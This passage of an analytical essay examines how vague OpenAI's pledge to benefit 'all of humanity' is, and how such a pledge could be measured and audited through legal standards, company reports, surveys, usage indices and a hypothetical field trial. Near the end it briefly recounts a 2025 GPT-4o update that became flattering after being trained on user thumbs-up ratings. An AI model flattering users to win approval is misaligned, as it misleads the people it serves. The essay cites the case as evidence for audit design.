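Altman's April 2026 principles neither replace nor mention the Charter, which remained on OpenAI's website. In the Charter, OpenAI repeatedly commits to doing things, but three of Altman's five principles open with something OpenAI believes or wants. OpenAI would not break a promise by failing to achieve something it only said it wanted.

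The fifth principle, adaptability, lets OpenAI change its positions as it learns more, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes as explicitly reserving the right to change course. Under the same principle, Altman promises to be open about such changes, and outsiders can test that promise. In April, Altman said he could imagine giving up some "empowerment" in exchange for resilience. On November 30, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its core belief is that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control. If OpenAI considers this a change of principle, it owes the public an explanation.

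### The case for leaving the words open

The best defense of the broad wording is that nobody could have specified AGI's benefits in advance. Someone who promised in 1900 that electricity would benefit everyone might have listed lamps and streetcars, but probably would not have thought of refrigerated vaccines. A precise list would have directed effort toward the wrong things, and a company could have delivered every item without achieving most of the good it was capable of.

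OpenAI's history supports this defense. Its aim of sharing its capabilities openly was one of its most testable, and may also have been one of the most dangerous to keep. By 2018, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. If it had bound itself to release everything, it might now have to publish a model that could help someone create a new pathogen. But predictions of harm can be wrong. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and now calls that worry misplaced.

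Broad terms also let people with different values cooperate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 1995 about "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on something without resolving every related question. The drafters of a constitution can all support freedom of speech while disagreeing about whether it protects advertising. If they had to settle every case first, they might never finish the constitution. Choi and Triantis observe that vague language can help people reach a deal because each side can interpret it the way it prefers.

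A pledge to benefit humanity has a reason to be vague beyond the developer's convenience, because people disagree about whether a good life depends mostly on wealth, freedom, faith or family. A company in San Francisco has no mandate to decide for them. A detailed definition of benefit might be easier to enforce but still be wrong for billions of people.

This is a strong reason not to list the benefits in advance, but a weaker reason to leave out everything else. OpenAI could admit that it doesn't know what AGI will do and still say who will judge the results, when, and which harms it will not accept. Countries with broadly worded constitutions also have courts to interpret them, whereas OpenAI mostly interprets its pledge itself.

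### What vagueness costs

The first disadvantage of vague wording is that an honest developer gets little credit for its pledge, because a dishonest developer could easily make the same one.

Vague wording also makes it hard for a company to show that it has kept its pledge. Whatever figures OpenAI puts in its annual report on the mission, critics can answer that the mission meant something else.

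Vague wording can also mean more than the company intended. Under a common rule of contract law, also found in the UNIDROIT Principles, courts prefer to interpret an unclear term against the side that supplied it. A mission is not an ordinary contract, so the rule would not apply directly. But an attorney general could use similar reasoning to argue that OpenAI chose the word "all" and should answer for everyone it fails to benefit. A specific promise, such as free access in 150 named countries, would at least limit what anyone could demand.

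American law gives some protection to companies that promote themselves in vague terms. Under the puffery rule, a company is not liable for praise so general or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." and won before a jury. In 2000 a federal appeals court reversed the decision, holding that the slogan alone was puffery. The court found that the slogan became misleading when Papa John's ran it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that those claims affected what people bought.

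Investors face a similar rule. In 2009 another federal appeals court dismissed a suit by JPMorgan Chase shareholders, partly because the bank's statements about its integrity and risk management were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

A court would probably treat "benefits all of humanity" in an advertisement as puffery, but it would be less likely to excuse the assurances about teenagers' safety that Florida cites.

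But the defense would embarrass any developer that used it, because the developer's lawyers would have to argue that no reasonable person relies on its central promise. It would also do little to help the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who are legally bound by their charity's purpose even if they call it advertising.

### Strategy or honest uncertainty

A drafter can choose vague wording to leave room to escape or because they can't predict the future. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, gives lawyers a checklist that helps separate these motives. The first two questions are whether vague wording would bring a strategic advantage and whether precise wording would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal. The third is whether precise wording would contain serious errors or omissions, or let the other side get around the rules.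 A drafter who was worried only about the third problem would be arguing that nobody could specify the benefits in advance.

Drafts and emails would show whether OpenAI kept its pledge vague mainly out of honest uncertainty or mainly to protect itself in court. Suppose a lawyer had proposed adding "and will publish a yearly estimate of how many people are worse off". A reply that nobody knows how to make such an estimate would suggest uncertainty, while a reply that plaintiffs would use it in court would suggest strategy.

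Outsiders can also look at where a company is precise. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment but gave the public no figure. This is only moderate evidence that the vagueness was strategic, because investors can refuse to pay until they get a number, and because profits are easier to count than benefits. The Pfizer agreement also mixed exact and vague terms, and both sides had good lawyers.

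Changes in wording over time are more informative. A developer that is vague out of ignorance should become more specific as it learns. Between 2016 and 2024, OpenAI went from a research laboratory to one of the world's best-known companies, and its mission statement lost most of its detail. OpenAI also wrote detailed safety policies during this period, so it may have moved the detail elsewhere. But those policies mostly cover dangerous models, and OpenAI has published nothing as specific about who should benefit.

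The most practical test is to ask OpenAI for an example of a clear failure. Vague words still have clear cases. Someone who can't say exactly where tallness begins can still say that a four-foot adult isn't tall. Thomas recommends adding precise illustrations to some vague terms, and OpenAI could do the same. It might say that it would have failed if half of humanity were poorer because of AI ten years after AGI arrived. It could say that without knowing what AGI's benefits will be, so uncertainty about them would be a poor explanation for refusing to name any outcome that would count as failure.

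## Proposals for measuring benefit

Even if OpenAI named an outcome it would count as failure, someone would still have to check whether it had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both have to report on their missions, but they choose what to measure. Researchers have better methods, though each suits only some interpretations of the pledge.

### What the companies must report

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires every public benefit corporation to send its shareholders a regular statement describing how it has promoted its public benefit. OpenAI agreed to issue an annual public report in addition to this statement.

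| | Delaware law | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every two years | At least once a year |
| Who receives it | Shareholders | The public |
| What it must contain | The board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment | "Progress toward its mission" |
| Independent check | Optional | None required |

The public should get its report sooner, but the shareholders' statement should be more informative, because the directors have to name their standards and give facts that match them. OpenAI Group owes its first statement to shareholders by about October 2027. It could meet both duties by publishing the shareholders' statement every year. Anthropic has no similar agreement with the attorneys general, but now that its shares trade on an exchange, anyone who buys a share is entitled to its statement.

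Under both rules, the company chooses how to measure its benefit to society. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in this choice. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly".

The rules for reporting money are much stricter. Anthropic's share-sale filing, which Lévesque cites, shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, describes a tax filing showing that the OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it as the country's largest charity by estimated assets. Neither organization has to estimate in these filings how many people it left better or worse off.

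OpenAI appears not to have published its first report yet. Around the late-October deadline, OpenAI's *Recent news* included an item on a new model, and its *Global Affairs* included one on a power grid program. Until the report is published, outsiders can't know how OpenAI plans to measure its progress, and critics have no figures to dispute.

### What critics asked OpenAI to report

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain named five indicators of whether OpenAI was using its new structure to advance its mission. The group wanted OpenAI to appoint a new independent director with relevant expertise and an independent, qualified chief executive for the nonprofit. It also wanted directors who sit on both boards to take their separate duties seriously, the Safety and Security Committee to have full-time staff and outside experts, and OpenAI to be more open with the public. Christiano's appointment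 met the request for a new director.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for OpenAI's first annual report:

- which decisions count as "safety and security" issues
- when and how the SSC has used its powers, including over the Hugging Face tests and the Pentagon contract
- what money, staff and technology the SSC has, with some specific numbers
- how OpenAI told the SSC about safety incidents, and what the committee did
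- how directors handle their duties to two boards
- whether OpenAI still promises to stop competing with a safer rival, and how it would do so
- whether the Foundation would keep its powers after OpenAI sells shares to the public
- how the company decides which directors are independent

Nearly all eight topics concern governance, and OpenAI could cover them fully without mentioning anyone whose life AI had changed. Even the indicator on openness is mostly about governance. The group complained that the public can't tell "how OpenAI's decisions are impacting their interests", but the three disclosures it requested were the terms of the Foundation's warrant, the document defining the SSC's powers and any plan for helping a rival.

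This choice is practical because OpenAI already has most of the information in its files and the attorneys general can act on it. The list is nearly complete under the procedural reading, but it would not help anyone find out whether people are worse off, lack a minimum or have received a fair share.

### What Anthropic chose to report

Anthropic has taken nearly the opposite approach. In its *Public Benefit Report*, a web page, the company sets itself five goals, which it calls pillars. They are solutions to the technical problems of AI safety, universal safe practices backed by law, stronger democracy and global stability, greater prosperity, and benefits "shared by everyone". The last goal is close to OpenAI's "all of humanity". The third is more contentious because it includes democracies holding the lead in AI, which many people in other countries may not consider a benefit to them.

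Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises "concrete proof of our progress" in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report*. One of her examples comes from Burkina Faso, where an aid team used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The team learned that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present, and it is now investigating why. This information is valuable, but to show that the women benefited, Anthropic would need a later count of attended births and a comparison with similar clinics that did not use Claude.

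Amodei also reports that security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The benefit depends on how many of those flaws were fixed, and how many of them attackers would otherwise have exploited.

She distinguishes the outcomes that Anthropic controls from those that depend on other people and governments, which would help a reader tell a broken pledge from an honest failure. The report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because the trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors, they are partly judging their own work.

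### Paying people to give up AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people pay for, so a free answer from ChatGPT adds almost nothing to it. In 2019 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and several colleagues proposed a supplement called GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. It adds consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it.

Researchers estimate what a product is worth to its users by offering them different sums to go without it for a month. If half of those offered $30 accept it, the median value is about $30. The researchers enforce some of the choices to give people a reason to answer honestly.

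In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis reported that American users of generative AI wanted $98 on average to give it up for a month. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gave an updated figure of $172 billion. These estimates support the claim that AI does more good than harm, but they measure only the benefits. A translator can value ChatGPT at $98 a month and still have lost $10,000 a year in income because of it. The method also understates what AI is worth to poor people, who accept smaller sums because they need the money more.

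Researchers can make the baseline explicit by choosing what they ask people to give up. Suppose the average user would want $90 a month to give up every chatbot, but only $15 to give up ChatGPT and keep its rivals. The user's gain is then $90 a month compared with a world without chatbots, but $15 compared with a world where only OpenAI is missing. If OpenAI reported the $90 as its own contribution, it would be taking credit for its competitors' products.

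People may also want a lot of money to give up something they wish did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that college students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for a month while their friends stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A student who writes essays with ChatGPT only because her classmates do might answer the same way. Researchers could check by asking both questions about chatbots.

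### Asking people how their lives are going

Surveys of life satisfaction include people who never use AI. In most countries, the polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 people each year to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. In the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, which averages three years of answers, Finland scored 7.7 and Afghanistan 1.4. Governments could use the ladder to set a minimum standard, such as no more than 5% of people rating their lives below 3, and check the survey results against it.

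The surveys are too small to detect most effects of AI. If answers typically vary by about two points from person to person, the margin of error on a change between two years is:

1.96 × √(2²/1,000 + 2²/1,000) ≈ 0.18 points

If AI made 5% of a country's people one point less satisfied, the country's average satisfaction would fall by only 0.05 points. In the United States, that 5% would be about 17 million people, but the fall in the average would probably go unnoticed. Even a large fall would not show that AI caused it.

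Experiments are better than observational studies at identifying causes. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median user had wanted about $100 to deactivate, but those who did reported slightly greater well-being afterward. Facebook therefore appeared beneficial when measured by consumer surplus but slightly harmful when measured by life satisfaction.

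OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users in 2025. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier on average. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, but not how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. To find out, OpenAI could pay a random group of users to stop for a month, as Allcott's team did.

### Counting use

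AI companies have by far the most data on how people use their products. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). For a 2025 study, OpenAI and outside economists used software to sort about 1.5 million conversations by topic without any person reading them. By June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work, so wage and output figures miss much of what ChatGPT does.

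The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, sorts conversations with Claude by occupation and place. For each country, Anthropic calculates:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the world's working-age population

In September 2025, Singapore scored about 4.6 on the index and Nigeria 0.2, meaning Nigerians used Claude a fifth as much as Nigeria's population would predict. The index suits the distributive reading because it measures each country's share of use. It can't show whether everyone reaches a minimum, since no score would change if use doubled in every country.

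Usage figures don't measure benefit either, because a conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice counts as health use, just like one that saves a life.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, rated how much AI providers disclosed in 2026. It rated the leading providers' sharing of usage information "significant" and their reporting of incidents and policy violations "moderate". It rated other providers "moderate" and "limited" on the same two measures.

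### Grading the companies

Outside scorecards cover conduct that a company might leave out of its own report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score was 40. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). OpenAI scored zero on disclosing how it acquires training data, although it had said in general terms that the data came from the internet, partners, users and trainers (Stanford CRFM, *OpenAI Transparency Report*).

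The average score was 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed the indicators and made the standards stricter in 2025, so the lower average that year does not necessarily mean companies became less open. The index measures only the disclosure part of the procedural reading, so a developer that fully disclosed that its model was dangerous could still score 100.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has independent experts grade AI companies on safety. Grading safety is closer to the side-constraint reading. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. No company scored above a D on preparing to control AI much more capable than people. Like the scores for the White House commitments, these grades depend on judgment and on what companies disclose.

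### One indicator in full

A field trial could show whether OpenAI's own product improves the lives of poor people, which none of these methods does. In a trial published in 2024, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random group of small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The adviser had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by roughly 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

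Suppose OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would measurably benefit poor farming households in Malawi. The numbers in this example are invented, but OpenAI could adopt similar ones.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | Yearly household spending per person, including the value of home-grown food |
| Baseline | Spending in the same year in similar villages without the ChatGPT offer |
| Threshold | An average gain of at least 5%, and no average loss among the poorer half |
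| Date | First interviews in early 2027, final interviews in early 2029, results by June 30, 2029 |
| Data source | A survey of 10,000 households in 400 villages, run by a university that OpenAI did not choose |

Every household gets the same phone and mobile data. In 200 villages chosen by lottery, the phones also come with ChatGPT and a lesson in Chichewa on how to use it. People elsewhere may use any AI they find, so the comparison shows what OpenAI's offer adds to what is already available. The effect is:

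effect = (average spending with the offer − average spending without it) ÷ average spending without it

For someone who spends $600 a year, a 5% gain is $30, six times what Esther spent on data. With typical differences in spending between households and villages, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for the whole sample and four for the poorer half.

| Result | Has OpenAI kept the promise? |
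|---|---|
| 9% average gain (range 6% to 12%), and a 7% gain among the poorer half (3% to 11%) | Yes |
| 4% average gain (1% to 7%) | Undecided, because the true gain may be above or below 5% |
| 1% average gain (−2% to 4%) | No, because the trial rules out a 5% gain |
| 9% average gain, but a 5% loss among the poorer half (1% to 9%) | No, because the poorer half lost |

If OpenAI had promised this result, a "no" to either question would be a breach. If it had promised only its best efforts, a bad result would be a missed target rather than a breach, and OpenAI would need a further deadline. For example, it could promise to publish an explanation within six months and pay for a remedy, such as the loans that Esther lacked. It would be in breach if it did neither.

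The trial in Malawi might cost $5 million, which OpenAI earns in about an hour. It would miss benefits such as new medicines and harms such as lost jobs in other countries. Success would be weak evidence that the rest of humanity benefits, but a clear failure would be enough to refute a promise that covers everyone.

### What can go wrong, and what an audit would fix

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The broader version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose a developer can raise weekly use 5% by spending either $100 million to improve its answers or $1 million to nag users with notifications. If it only has to report weekly use, it will be tempted to send the notifications.

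In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. An auditor who confirmed every thumbs-up could still have missed the problem. A test is harder to game if it combines measures that are hard to raise together, such as use and life satisfaction, and if some of its details are kept secret. In the Malawi trial, OpenAI should not know which villages are taking part, because it could give them a better model.

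A company that chooses its measures after seeing the results can usually find some that look good. If it tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An audit can prevent this if the company names its measures in advance and the auditor checks that it reports them all. An auditor who checks only the published measures may certify a report that is accurate but misleading.

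No auditor can settle how much of an industry's effect is due to one firm, because the answer depends on the baseline chosen. If three developers each claimed the full $172 billion a year that generative AI is worth to American consumers, their claims would total $516 billion. They could avoid counting the same benefit more than once by each reporting what it adds beyond its rivals, along with one shared figure for the whole industry.

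Auditing a company's records can't supply missing data on non-users. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, but checking their answers would not add data on people who don't use Claude. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, and about seven billion people don't use its products in a given week. If each user gained $100 a year, an average loss of about $17 a year among everyone else would cancel the gain. Finding such a loss would require a survey of the general population.

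Independent audits are most useful for catching false or incomplete figures. An auditor could check whether the reported 1.2 billion weekly users are all different people, or whether OpenAI counted all the incidents it knew about. Regulators can also demand records that a company would not show an auditor it had invited. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in October to hand over documents on their safety incidents and safeguards.

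The outside groups in OpenAI's November pilot assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not their effects on the public. But the pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication that would also suit an auditor of the annual mission report. That auditor's most important job would be to check that OpenAI had reported every measure it named the year before, including any that got worse.
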